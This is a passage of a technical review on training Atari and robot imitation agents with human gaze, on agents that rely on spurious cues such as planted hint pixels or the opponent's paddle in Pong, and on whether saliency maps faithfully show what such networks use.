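The rerun's stronger baseline probably explains part of the difference. In Ms. Pac-Man, ordinary behavioural cloning scored 1,959 in the rerun, while Saran and colleagues got 1,348 and 1,590 with CGL in 2021. In Breakout, it scored 6.8, compared with 3.7 and 2.9 with CGL. If better demonstrations and tuning already fix the mistakes that gaze would have corrected, the gaze loss has little left to improve. In Road Runner, however, the rerun's baseline was weaker than the 2021 baseline with 300 minutes of data.

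How people record demonstrations can also affect how useful their gaze is for training. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) compares several devices for demonstrating tasks to a robot. Gaze from the most natural condition consistently improved the trained policy, while gaze recorded with other devices sometimes made it worse than a policy trained without gaze. Similarly, players who can pause an Atari game at every frame may look at different things from players who can't.

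Training both methods on both datasets with the same code would distinguish between these explanations. Until then, the rerun is the better estimate of what CGL adds to a well-tuned imitator, because it includes several training runs and a baseline that was also tuned. The 13 percent figure for GABRIL needs more caution because it comes from the method's own developers.

### Other agents trained with gaze

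Banayeeanzade and colleagues show saliency maps for GABRIL in CARLA, a driving simulator, not in Atari. The maps show two moments of a left turn, first when the car waits at a traffic light and then when it gives way to a bicycle. GABRIL's map is bright at the bicycle, the oncoming cars and the road the car is about to enter, while the ordinary network's map is hard to interpret.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues conclude that the map shows what the agent attends to when it makes a decision. But the map shows activations in the layer they trained to match gaze, so it would look sensible even if the later layers did not use the bicycle. A better test would be to remove the bicycle from the image and check whether the car still gives way.

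*Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (Thammineni, Manjunatha and Esfahani, 2020) describes an agent that predicts a gaze map. In each frame, a gate, which is a small network that outputs 0 or 1, controls whether the map reaches the part of the agent that chooses the action. In Breakout, the gate is closed while the ball moves away from the paddle and opens as the ball comes back. This makes sense because the paddle's movements matter most when the ball is coming down.

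The pictures show the predicted gaze and whether the gate is open, but not what the agent's choice of action depends on. When the gate is open, the gaze map is available, but the agent doesn't necessarily use it. Gaze can still influence the action when the gate is closed, because the action network also receives features from the network that learned to predict gaze. This may help explain why the agent scored 305 in Seaquest, compared with 104 for behavioural cloning, even though the gate was open in only about 7 percent of frames.

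Thammineni and colleagues also tried a gate that opened at random. It beat behavioural cloning in five of six games, and the learned gate beat the random one in all six. The timing of the gate therefore seems to matter, although some of their baselines were weak. Their behavioural cloning agent scored 528 in Centipede, where Zhang and colleagues had reached 6,170 on the same dataset.

Results for AGIL, which feeds predicted gaze to the network during play, vary just as widely. Zhang and colleagues reported that it improved on behavioural cloning by 115 percent on average. Saran and colleagues found gains of 10 percent with 15 minutes of data and 52 percent with 300 minutes. Their network with AGIL's two pathways but no gaze gained 28 percent with 300 minutes, so part of AGIL's advantage came from the larger network. In the 2025 rerun, AGIL gained 3.5 percent.

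In *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance*, Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test on Atari-HEAD, using recordings of a single player. The table compares the scores for two games.

| Study | Asterix, BC | Asterix, AGIL | Breakout, BC | Breakout, AGIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 412 | 592 | 1.3 | 16.1 |
| Thammineni and colleagues | 247 | 410 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
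| Saran and colleagues, 15 minutes | 285 | 275 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Saran and colleagues, 300 minutes | 517 | 455 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | 645 | 685 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Prabhakar and colleagues | 306 | 228 | – | – |

In Asterix, AGIL beats behavioural cloning in three of the six rows. In Breakout, its advantage disappears where the baseline is strongest. Prabhakar and colleagues also found AGIL slightly behind in Freeway but ahead in Seaquest, where it scored 193 points against 139.

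Gaze helped much more in the paper's own agent, which chooses actions with hand-written logical rules. The agent estimates the probability of facts such as "the player is close to an enemy" and multiplies each probability by the share of predicted gaze that falls on the objects involved. This raised the score from 2,519 to 6,308 in Asterix, from 454 to 502 in Seaquest and from 24.6 to 30.0 in Freeway. Gaze may be easier to use here because it only has to select among a few named objects, whereas a convolutional network first has to learn what the objects are.

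### Whether the gaze itself matters

A gaze loss could help for reasons that have little to do with human attention. It might direct the network toward moving objects, keep it from relying on the background, or make overfitting harder. Separating these effects requires training with maps that don't come from human gaze data.

Saran and colleagues ran one such control for BCO. They replaced the gaze map with a motion map, the difference between the first and last frames of the stack, and tuned its weight over the same nine values. With 15 minutes of demonstrations, the average gain over ordinary BCO was 134.3 percent with motion and 160.9 percent with gaze. With 300 minutes, the average gain was 212.9 percent with motion and 343.6 percent with gaze.

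The larger gap comes from Centipede, where gaze raised the score by 4,460 percent and motion by 1,894 percent. Across the other 16 games that have a percentage for both, gaze and motion each raised the score by an average of 108 percent. Gaze scored higher than motion in four of the 20 games, motion scored higher in six, and they tied in ten. With 15 minutes of data, each was ahead in six games and they tied in eight.

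Many of the ties are suspicious. In Name This Game, the motion and gaze agents both scored exactly 2,770 in every one of their 30 games, with either amount of data. In Freeway, the motion, gaze and gaze-modulated dropout agents all averaged 21.30 with a standard error of 0.21, again with either amount. The simplest explanation is that these agents perform the same movements whatever is on the screen, perhaps by holding one button down. If so, an activation map that follows human gaze would not explain their actions. The control therefore gives little evidence that gaze is better than motion for BCO, and there is no motion control for behavioural cloning or T-REX.

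The 2025 rerun also included OREO, a method that uses no gaze. It finds objects in the image and randomly hides whole ones from the network during training. Its average gain over behavioural cloning was 13.0 percent, the same as GABRIL's, and its median gain was slightly higher, at 9.9 percent. Combining the two methods gave a gain of 21.9 percent, so the gaze loss seems to add something that hiding objects does not.

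Gaze also adds little to predicting what people do, at least when the network has enough other information. Krauss and Yairi (2026), in *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, trained networks to predict players' actions in all 20 Atari-HEAD games, with and without gaze maps as an extra input. They measured accuracy as the margin over always guessing the most common action. Removing the gaze maps cut this margin by a median of 2 to 3 percent. Removing everything more than about 6 degrees from the player's gaze cut it by 35 to 44 percent. In five games, the network with all the inputs did worse than the one without only the gaze maps.

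AGIL's much larger gains in prediction may have come partly from the motion information in its gaze maps. Krauss and Yairi gave their networks two consecutive frames, which already contain that information. However, their result concerns gaze as an input, and a gaze loss could still help a network learn from few demonstrations.

Computer-generated maps can sometimes replace gaze. In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model to pick out the objects that mattered in each stretch of a driving demonstration, and built the target maps from these. In CARLA, the trained agent had a driving score of 62.4 on familiar routes and 30.2 on new ones, compared with 47.8 and 12.2 for behavioural cloning. The best method using human gaze scored about two points lower than *AutoFocus-IL* on both. This shows that training towards relevant objects can work about as well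 without an eye tracker. It doesn't show that generated maps are better than gaze, because the lead is smaller than the standard errors and the training loss also differs from GABRIL's.

The most complete set of controls comes from robotics. In *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people operated a robot through its cameras while an eye tracker recorded where they looked on the screen. The researchers then trained a model to turn images and a written instruction into movements, using an added KL loss between the model's attention and the recorded gaze. Over 18 tasks, the success rate rose from 48.1 to 58.6 percent. As controls, they repeated the training on six of the tasks with other target maps.

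| Target for the model's attention | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 59.5 |
| uniform map | 49.5 |
| spot in the centre | 55.5 |
| gaze estimated by an existing network | 67.2 |
| recorded gaze | 73.5 |

The uniform and central maps made the robot perform worse, so the benefit does not come from just any attention loss. Estimated gaze gave a little over half of the improvement, and recorded gaze was best in all six tasks. This comparison is much stronger evidence for gaze than the motion control in Atari, because it separates the effect of the map's content from the effect of adding a loss.

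The results also depend heavily on the weight of the loss. Recorded gaze gave 73.5 percent with a weight of 0.001, but 58.0 percent with 0.01 and 38.0 percent with 10, both below the model trained without gaze. If the other maps work best at different weights, a comparison at a single weight would make them look worse than they are. Pani and colleagues also show attention maps in which the trained model focuses on the button of a rice cooker and on a syringe, but the loss trained this same attention. For Atari, a similar experiment would train imitators with uniform, central, motion and recorded gaze maps, tune the weight separately for each, and compare the scores and the blur maps.

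## Using saliency maps to find agents that rely on the wrong cue

An agent can score well by relying on a cue that is only correlated with good play, and nobody may notice until the correlation no longer holds. One of the main arguments for saliency maps is that they could expose such an agent earlier. In imitation learning, this problem usually takes the form of causal confusion, in which the imitator relies on a cue that accompanies the demonstrator's action but does not cause it.

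### The brake light and the confounded games

The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019). Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings, which show the windscreen and a dashboard light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. For one of the networks, the dashboard is covered. Both predict the driver's actions accurately, but only the network that can't see the dashboard drives well. The network that can see it has learned to brake when the light is on, but when the network is driving, the light stays off until it brakes.

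Testing on held-out recordings doesn't catch this mistake, because they contain the same coincidence as the training recordings and a network that follows the light does well on them too. An intervention on the light would reveal it. If A is the driver's action and X is the light, then P(A = brake | X = on) is close to 1 in the recordings. But P(A = brake | do(X = on)), the probability of braking when someone else switches the light on, is the driver's ordinary rate of braking. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, an imitator that matches the demonstrator under all such interventions must have identified the true causes of the actions.

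Researchers added a misleading cue to Pong, Enduro and UpNDown by drawing the demonstrator's previous action as a small white number in the lower left of the screen. Later papers call these altered games "confounded". The demonstrator, a trained PPO agent, often repeats its last action, so the number predicts the next one well. But when the imitator plays, the number shows the imitator's own last action, so an imitator that follows the number keeps repeating that action. In Pong, the network given the number predicted held-out actions better than the one without it, but scored fewer points.

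### The hint-pixel experiment

Greydanus and colleagues had already tested whether their blur maps could expose an imitator of this kind. They added hint pixels to the top of each frame, one for each possible action, to encode the action that a strong expert agent considered most probable. They then used behavioural cloning, training networks to predict the expert's actions from these frames. They trained control networks the same way, but with random values in the hint pixels.

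After three million frames of training, all the agents scored at or above the human baselines. The researchers could not tell by watching them play which agents could use the hint pixels and which were controls that had to rely on the game itself. But the saliency maps distinguished them in all three games, because the hint pixels stood out on the maps of the agents that could use them.

The two kinds of agent played equally well because the expert agent kept supplying correct hint pixels. In a confounded game, by contrast, the number becomes misleading once the imitator is playing. Greydanus and colleagues did not report how the agents given hints played without them, which would have shown how much those agents depended on the hints.

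Thirty-one university students also compared a hint-trained agent with a control agent in Breakout. They first watched ordinary videos of both agents, then the same videos with saliency maps, and each time said which agent they thought had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video alone | Video with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% (11 students) | 58.1% (18) |
| Hint-trained agent | 48.4% (15) | 25.8% (8) |
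| Can't tell | 16.1% (5) | 16.1% (5) |

The maps helped, but 13 of the 31 students still did not pick the control agent. On a separate question, 21 students correctly said that the hint-trained agent mainly used the hint pixels, so at least three students recognised the cue without concluding that the other agent was more robust. The survey is also small. If the 26 students who chose an agent after seeing the maps had guessed, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8 percent of the time. All the students saw the maps second, and no comparison group watched the plain videos twice, so some of the change may come from a second viewing.

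Hint pixels are an easy test for a saliency map. The researchers knew where to look and had a control agent for comparison. The cue was in a part of the screen where nothing else happens, so a viewer was unlikely to mistake it for something a good player would use. It consisted of isolated pixels, which a blur removes almost completely. It also showed the agent which action to choose in every frame, so removing it was bound to change the logits a lot. A cue that only occasionally decides between two actions would show up much more faintly, especially since the saliency score squares the changes.

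In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) found that behavioural cloning networks trained on ordinary Pong frames relied on the score display, a cue the researchers had not planted. These networks played badly both in the unchanged game and when the score was covered. Networks trained with the score covered could play both versions.

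A blur map of such a network might suggest that it relies on the score, but could not confirm it. The score display can appear bright even if blurring it only shifts all the logits equally, which does not affect the choice of action. Covering the score and counting the points the agent then earns avoids this ambiguity. Park and colleagues developed OREO, the object-hiding method from the 2025 rerun, to stop networks from relying on any single object.

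### Gaze training in confounded games

If people don't look at misleading cues, training a network towards their gaze should make it less likely to use those cues. Two studies tested this by training imitators on Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen. Saran and colleagues compared behavioural cloning with and without their coverage-based gaze loss (CGL) in 20 games, using 15 minutes of play for each. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested CGL and GABRIL in 15 games. The table shows how each method's score changed relative to its own score in the ordinary games.

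| Study | Measure | BC | CGL | GABRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saran and colleagues | average change in score with the cue | −47.8% | −34.0% | – |
| | average lead over BC with the cue | – | 571% | – |
| | median lead over BC with the cue | – | 49% | – |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | average change in score with the cue | −30% | −30% | −22% |
| | average lead over BC with the cue | – | 0.8% | 27.1% |
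| | median lead over BC with the cue | – | −1.3% | 21.5% |

The average lead of 571 percent comes mostly from Hero, where behavioural cloning fell from 13,255 points to 110 when the cue was added, while CGL fell from 19,023 to 10,038. Without Hero, the average lead is about 100 percent. The median lead of 49 percent is barely higher than the 47 percent CGL had in the ordinary games, so in most games its advantage with the cue may be much the same as its advantage without the cue.

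The difference between the average losses is also fragile. CGL held up better than behavioural cloning in 11 of the 20 games and worse in eight. Both fell to zero in Montezuma's Revenge. In Enduro, CGL's score rose from 4.2 to 8.3 with the cue, which enters the average as a 98 percent gain. Without that game, the average losses are 47 percent for behavioural cloning and 41 percent for CGL. In Name This Game, both methods scored 15 to 20 percent higher with the misleading number on the screen. The number is unlikely to have helped, so scores probably vary a lot from one training run to the next.

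In the 2025 results, which rest on eight trained networks per game and method, CGL offers no protection against the cue. It beat behavioural cloning in only seven of the 15 confounded games. GABRIL did so in 14, and its average lead was twice the 13.0 percent it had in the ordinary games. This is reasonable evidence that GABRIL reduces the harm done by the cue and does not just improve play in general. OREO's lead was slightly smaller with the cue (11.3 percent) than without it (13.0 percent).

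GABRIL reduces the harm but does not remove it. Its agents' scores still fell by 22 percent on average when the number was present, and by 61 percent in Demon Attack, whereas an agent that ignored the number would score about the same with or without it. Behavioural cloning lost 30 percent, so GABRIL avoided roughly a quarter of the loss.

The test also favours gaze. Saran and colleagues added the number to existing recordings, so the players never saw it. Players do sometimes look at cues that belong to the game, such as the score or an oxygen bar, and the gaze maps then include them.

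### The missing maps

Neither paper shows a saliency map of an Atari agent trained in a confounded game. Saran and colleagues' maps come from ordinary Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, and those for GABRIL come from the driving simulator. Gaze-trained agents score better, but the idea that they do so by ignoring the cue is an inference from their scores. A gaze loss could also help an agent recover from its mistakes or avoid getting stuck, while the cue still influences its choices.

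Hero would be the best game to examine, because behavioural cloning and CGL differ most there. If the explanation is right, the number should be bright on a blur map of the behavioural cloning network and much darker on a map of the CGL network. The cue is small and in a known corner, so this test would be as easy as the one with the hint pixels. Showing a random number during play and comparing the scores would be a useful second check.

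De Haan and colleagues made pictures of what an imitator uses in confounded Pong, although not with a saliency map. They compressed each frame into 30 numbers and trained one policy that could work with any subset of them. They then had the policy play with different subsets to find the one that scored best. To see what this subset contained, they replaced the discarded numbers with random values and turned the result back into pictures. The ball and paddles stayed the same across these pictures, while the digit changed or became unreadable. This is stronger evidence that the policy ignores the digit than a dark spot on an overlay, because the discarded numbers never reach the part of the agent that chooses the action.

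Prabhakar and colleagues make a similar inference from scores alone. Their rule-based agent got worse at Asterix as it received more training data, unless it also used gaze. They believe that the agent without gaze picked up accidental correlations in the recordings and that using gaze prevented this. They did not plant a cue or show saliency maps. Their agent learns a weight for each of its readable rules, so comparing the weights with and without gaze would test their explanation more directly.

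Reward networks may have the same problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments by Tien and colleagues in which networks learned rewards for three robot tasks from pairwise comparisons of behaviours. The networks relied on the wrong cues even with many comparisons. Saran and colleagues planted their cue only for behavioural cloning, so it is still unknown whether gaze protects a T-REX reward network.

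### Misleading cues in the places where people look

A gaze map marks places, and one place can contain both a good cue and a bad one. In Seaquest, the player's submarine points in the direction it last moved. Players look at the submarine often because they need to know where it is, but its direction also reveals the previous action, much like the number in a confounded game. An imitator that reads the submarine's position and one that copies its direction would both have a bright submarine on their saliency maps, so a gaze loss would not discourage either.

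The coarse grid of the last convolutional layer makes this worse. In a network with DQN's layers, each cell covers nearly half the width of the frame. When a player looks at an object near the lower left corner, the cells where the gaze loss encourages activity may also cover the number drawn there. The loss acts on whole cells, so it cannot separate the object from the number.

### The copycat problem

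An imitator can work out the last action even when no number on the screen shows it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that a network can recover it by comparing the last two frames. For example, if the paddle has moved left, the last action was "left". They call an imitator that repeats this action a copycat, and expect the problem when the demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time and past actions are easy to recover from past frames. Most Atari recordings meet both conditions.

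Suppose a player changes action once every ten frames. Copying the previous action is then correct 90 percent of the time, which looks like excellent imitation. But an agent that only copies and starts at rest never moves.

*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that other papers call this the inertia problem or simply causal confusion, and that imitators commonly infer past actions even when their input doesn't include them. Leaving out earlier frames would prevent this, but the agent often needs them, for example to know about objects that have just passed out of sight, as Chuang, Yang and colleagues explain in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022).

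De Haan and colleagues cite an example from simulated driving. A network that received the car's past path predicted held-out actions better than one without it, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

A saliency map is poorly suited to finding a copycat, an agent that repeats its last action. A copycat infers that action from the movement of its own character, so the character would be bright on the map, as it would be for a competent agent. Blurring the character in one frame of the stack at a time would give more information. An agent that needs only its current position should respond mainly to the newest frame, while a copycat has to compare the newest frame with an older one. Even then, an agent that properly uses its own speed would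 produce much the same map as a copycat.

Training with gaze does not solve the problem either, because people look at their character in old frames as well as new ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say they did not design GABRIL for this kind of confusion. Saran and colleagues' behavioural cloning network takes a single frame, so it can't compare frames, but their BCO network takes four.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

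In Pong, saliency maps that looked sensible did not reveal a serious weakness. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found it with an agent that chooses its moves using a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about named objects and the distances between them. The tree moved the paddle according to its vertical distance from the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball.

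This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle at 10,000 moments of random play and found a correlation of 0.996. The opponent's paddle is therefore almost as good a guide as the ball, and it may even be more reliable because the ball flickers on the screen.

The researchers then tested ordinary convolutional agents trained on the game's score rather than on demonstrations. PPO agents averaged 16.4 points in normal Pong, where the maximum is 21 and random play gives −20.7. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but kept it playing, these agents did no better than random play, and DQN agents' scores collapsed similarly. Agents don't need to see the opponent to play well, since a decision-tree agent that never received the opponent's position averaged 17.5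 points in normal Pong and could also play against the invisible opponent.

In the normal game, the convolutional agents' saliency maps highlighted the agent's own paddle, the ball and the opponent. Most viewers would take this to mean that the agent was playing well, following the ball and aiming past the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on the faithfulness of such maps.

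That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. The maps marked the opponent as important, and the agents did depend on it. The maps may also have been right to highlight the ball. Suppose an agent moves its paddle to the average of the ball's height and the opponent's height. In normal play both are at, say, 100, so the paddle goes to 100, and blurring either object changes the output. If the opponent disappears and its contribution drops to 0, the paddle goes to 50 and misses the ball. An agent can therefore use the ball and have a correct saliency map, but still fail completely when the opponent is removed.

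Removing the opponent also creates frames that the agent never saw in training. Delfosse and colleagues therefore made another version of the game, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving once it has returned the ball. This version better tests whether an agent uses the opponent as a stand-in for the ball, because each frame looks normal and only the link between opponent and ball is broken.

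An imitator trained on recordings of Pong would encounter the same correlation, because the height of the opponent's paddle would predict a good player's moves almost as well as the ball's height. A saliency map of such an imitator would probably not reveal the problem by itself, since a good player also has reasons to watch the opponent. The decision tree revealed the problem because it explicitly includes the distance between the two paddles, whereas a saliency map can only highlight each paddle separately. Neither of the two gaze studies with confounded games included Pong.

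## Whether a saliency map is faithful to the network

Delfosse and colleagues doubted that the Pong agents' saliency maps were faithful. A map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the network's output depends on. Huber and colleagues call this fidelity, and require that the pixels a map marks as most relevant be the ones that matter most to the agent's strategy.

How plausible a saliency map looks doesn't show whether it is faithful to the network. Huber and colleagues warn that user studies alone might only measure how convincing the maps look. Agreement with human gaze doesn't establish faithfulness either, because a network may use different information than a human player does. Suppose a Pong player watches the ball, while a network ignores the ball and moves its paddle to the height of the opponent's. A map that highlights the ball would match the player's gaze better than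 one that highlights the opponent's paddle, even though only the second would be correct.

Faithfulness also depends on the question the map is used to answer. A blur map correctly records how much the logits changed when the program blurred each spot, because that is what the program measured. People make errors when they use the map to answer a broader question, such as which objects the agent uses to play.

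### How a correctly computed map can mislead

Blurring creates frames that the game never draws, and a network can respond to them in ways that never occur during play. Suppose a Space Invaders network has learned to dodge when a grey shot appears above the ship. Blurring the edge of a white shield creates a grey patch in the same place, and the logit for dodging rises by 2. The shield gets a saliency score of ½ · 2² = 2, although the network ignores intact shields. In experiments by Huber and colleagues, agents sometimes estimated a higher future score for a completely obscured frame than for the original.

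Flat regions cause the opposite error, because blurring hardly changes them. In Enduro, the ground turns white when it snows, and a network might then steer differently, but blurring white ground leaves it white. With the 3-pixel blur width that Greydanus and colleagues used, a pixel 9 pixels inside a flat region changes by only about 0.1 percent of the brightness step at the region's edge. Most of the ground would be black on the map, however strongly the network responded to its brightness.

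Blurring one location at a time can miss cues that carry the same information. Suppose a logit in a Pong network is the larger of two signals, one from the ball and one from the opponent's paddle, and both are 1. Removing either object leaves the logit at 1, so both objects get a saliency score of 0, even though removing both would reduce the logit to 0. This could easily happen in Pong, where the opponent's paddle closely follows the ball. Blurring locations in pairs would reveal the dependence, but a grid of 256 locations has 32,640 pairs.

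A gradient map of the same network is wrong in a different way. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, describe how max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest of several values, passes the gradient only to the largest input. If the ball's signal is 1.01 and the opponent's is 1, only the ball gets credit.

Networks from different training runs may also rely on different cues when several would work. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. The proof starts from the fact that one model can rely more on the first of two such features while an equally good model relies more on the second. A complete ranking has to place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

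A saliency map of a single network avoids this contradiction because the map can differ between networks. But testing a claim about a training method, such as that gaze supervision makes networks respond to the ball, requires maps of many networks.

Scaling a saliency map can hide how strongly a network responds. Suppose the ball, the paddle and the wall score 4, 1 and 0 for one network, and 0.004, 0.001 and 0 for another. If researchers divide each map by its own maximum, both maps become 1, 0.25 and 0 and look identical. Several of Saran and colleagues' Freeway agents probably made the same movements whatever was on the screen, yet a scaled map could still show a bright car. Printing the original maximum next to each map would show readers how strong the response was.

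Adding up saliency by object can also cause problems. In the custom Pong games of Beylier and colleagues, blur and gradient maps gave the agent's score display more weight than relevance propagation did. The researchers suggest that saliency from the paddle spilled onto the display when the paddle was near the top of the screen. This is plausible for blur maps, since each blurred patch extends well beyond its centre.

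Beylier and colleagues also found that doubling the size of the ball gave it much more relevance even before training. This may correctly describe the untrained network, because a larger ball fills more of its input. But it means that high relevance on a large, bright object is not evidence that the network has learned to use that object.

### Replacing trained weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test for whether a map depends on what the network has learned:

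1. Make a saliency map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random values, and make a new map of the same image.
3. Do the same with the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

If a saliency map barely changes when the network's weights are randomized, it can't be showing what the network has learned. Guided backpropagation failed this test because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially and passed.

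Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. In its map of a bird photograph, the bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been given random weights. But the signs of the map's values had become scrambled, so a rank correlation that included the signs fell to about zero almost immediately. An overlay that shows only absolute values would hide the scrambling.

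Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95 percent of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Some of their maps still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. An edge detector, which involves no training, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. Atari frames are full of sharp outlines on plain backgrounds, so a map can easily look sensible just because it traces edges.

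Passing the test is not enough to make a method faithful. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that maps of pure noise pass easily. One common measure of similarity between maps A and B, the structural similarity index, contains the factor

(2σ(AB) + C) / (σ(A)² + σ(B)² + C),

where σ(AB) is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ(A)² and σ(B)² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of 0. If both variances are 0.05 and C is 0.0009, the factor is 0.009, so the test counts the map as almost completely changed.

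Failing the test doesn't prove a map unfaithful either, because a network with a random output layer still has its trained lower layers. If those layers don't respond to a lake in the background, no later layer can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the output layer is randomized. Binder and colleagues also gave one layer at a time random weights in ResNet-34, a network with connections that bypass some of its layers. The network's outputs before and after were still clearly correlated, so similar maps were to be expected.

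Binder and colleagues did this analysis because two kinds of test disagreed. Guided backpropagation and relevance propagation did better than gradient maps when the researchers hid the regions each map marked as important and measured the effect on the output, but worse in the randomisation test. Several of the researchers had helped to develop relevance propagation, but the arguments about noise and the lower layers don't depend on that.

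### A benchmark on Atari agents

Huber and colleagues ran the randomisation test on Atari agents, together with a test of whether the highlighted pixels affect the output. They trained one DQN agent each for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and used 1,000 frames per game. They compared five methods that change the input and rerun the network:

- Occlusion sensitivity covers one square patch at a time with a single colour.
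- The 2018 blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, which they call noise sensitivity, adds up the squared changes in all the outputs.
- SARFA scores changes that are specific to the chosen action.
- RISE covers the frame with many random masks and gives each pixel the average output when it is visible.
- LIME divides the frame into patches of similar pixels, hides random combinations of them and fits a simple linear model to the results.

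In the randomisation test, most methods' maps depended on the trained weights about as much as those of the best gradient methods did in earlier studies. The blur method's maps, however, depended little on the output layer, which most directly influences the agent's decision. Using black patches instead of blurred ones barely changed this. Scoring only the change in the chosen action's output made the maps depend far more on the trained weights.

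The formula for the blur score helps explain why. Let Δh be the change in the last hidden layer when the program blurs a spot, and let W be the weights that turn this layer into n outputs. The score is then

S = ½ ‖W Δh‖².

If the weights in W are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance v, the average score is ½ n v ‖Δh‖². Scaling the map removes the constant factor, so the average map depends on how much the hidden layer changed but not on what the output layer does with that change. The change in a single action's output is w · Δh, where w is that action's row of weights. Its average over random weights is 0, so maps of this change have no pattern in common.

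Despite this flaw, the blur method is still useful because it can show that a hidden layer responds to the ball. But the resulting map may give little information about which action the ball makes more likely.

In the second test, an insertion test, Huber and colleagues began with a frame that was all black or filled with random noise. They then uncovered 84 pixels at a time, starting with those that the saliency map ranked highest, and reran the network after each step. If the map is right, the output should rise early, which gives a large area under the curve.

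They measured two outputs separately: the network's estimate of the future score for the chosen action, and that action's advantage, which is its estimate minus the average over all actions. The table gives the areas for the advantage, which is closer to the choice of action.

| Game and starting frame | Blur method | SARFA, black patches | SARFA, blurred patches | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
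| Ms. Pac-Man, black | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, noise | −0.03 | −0.74 | 1.12 | −0.22 |
| Breakout, black | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Breakout, noise | −1.52 | −0.92 | −0.40 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite, black | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Frostbite, noise | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders, black | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Space Invaders, noise | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.89 |

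The blur method beat random maps in all four games when the test began with a black frame, but in only one when it began with noise. Across both outputs, it beat random maps in 11 of 16 comparisons and was the best method in none. Huber and colleagues used a blur radius of 3 pixels because a radius of 2, which had done better in their tuning runs, exceeded their limit of three seconds per map.

SARFA's results depend heavily on the test. It did best of the four columns with black patches whenever the test began with a black frame, and with blurred patches whenever the test began with noise. The formula was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how the method and the test obscured the frame. A good result on black frames shows mainly that the map predicts what happens when black covers part of the screen.

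Occlusion sensitivity was often the best method for the estimate of future score. In Frostbite, it reached an area of 5.65 with black patches and a black starting frame, compared with 0.58 for the blur method and 0.51 for random maps. Huber and colleagues conclude that no method identifies the most relevant region in general, and advise researchers to define their question before choosing a method. They also warn against adjusting a method's settings until its maps look reasonable, because this selects for plausible maps rather than faithful ones.

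An insertion test has some of the same weaknesses as the maps. Its half-uncovered frames never occur in the game, and the area can be negative because some agents give strongly negative values to a fully obscured frame. Redundant cues also affect the test differently from the blur method. In the Pong example where the logit is the larger of two equal signals, uncovering either object raises the logit from 0 to 1, so a map scores better on the test if it ranks at least one of them highly. The blur method correctly gives each object a score of 0, because removing one alone doesn't change the logit.

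The results also describe only four networks, and none of them is an imitator trained with gaze.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Some saliency methods have limits that better tests can't remove. Suppose someone sees only a feature's saliency score and must decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as whether its output rises or falls when the feature increases slightly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for a certain family of methods, no rule for making this decision is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

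The family consists of methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores of all features add up to

f(x) − average of f(X),

where f(x) is the output for the actual input and the average runs over a set of baseline inputs X, such as a single black image. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to different combinations of the others.

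Three small networks show how this goes wrong. Each takes one input, the brightness x of a single pixel. The current value of x is 0.5, and the baseline is 0 (black).

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Score of the pixel | Effect of slightly more brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises steadily, f(x) = 2x | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| rises to 1 at x = 0.4, then stays level | 0 | 1 | 1 | no change |
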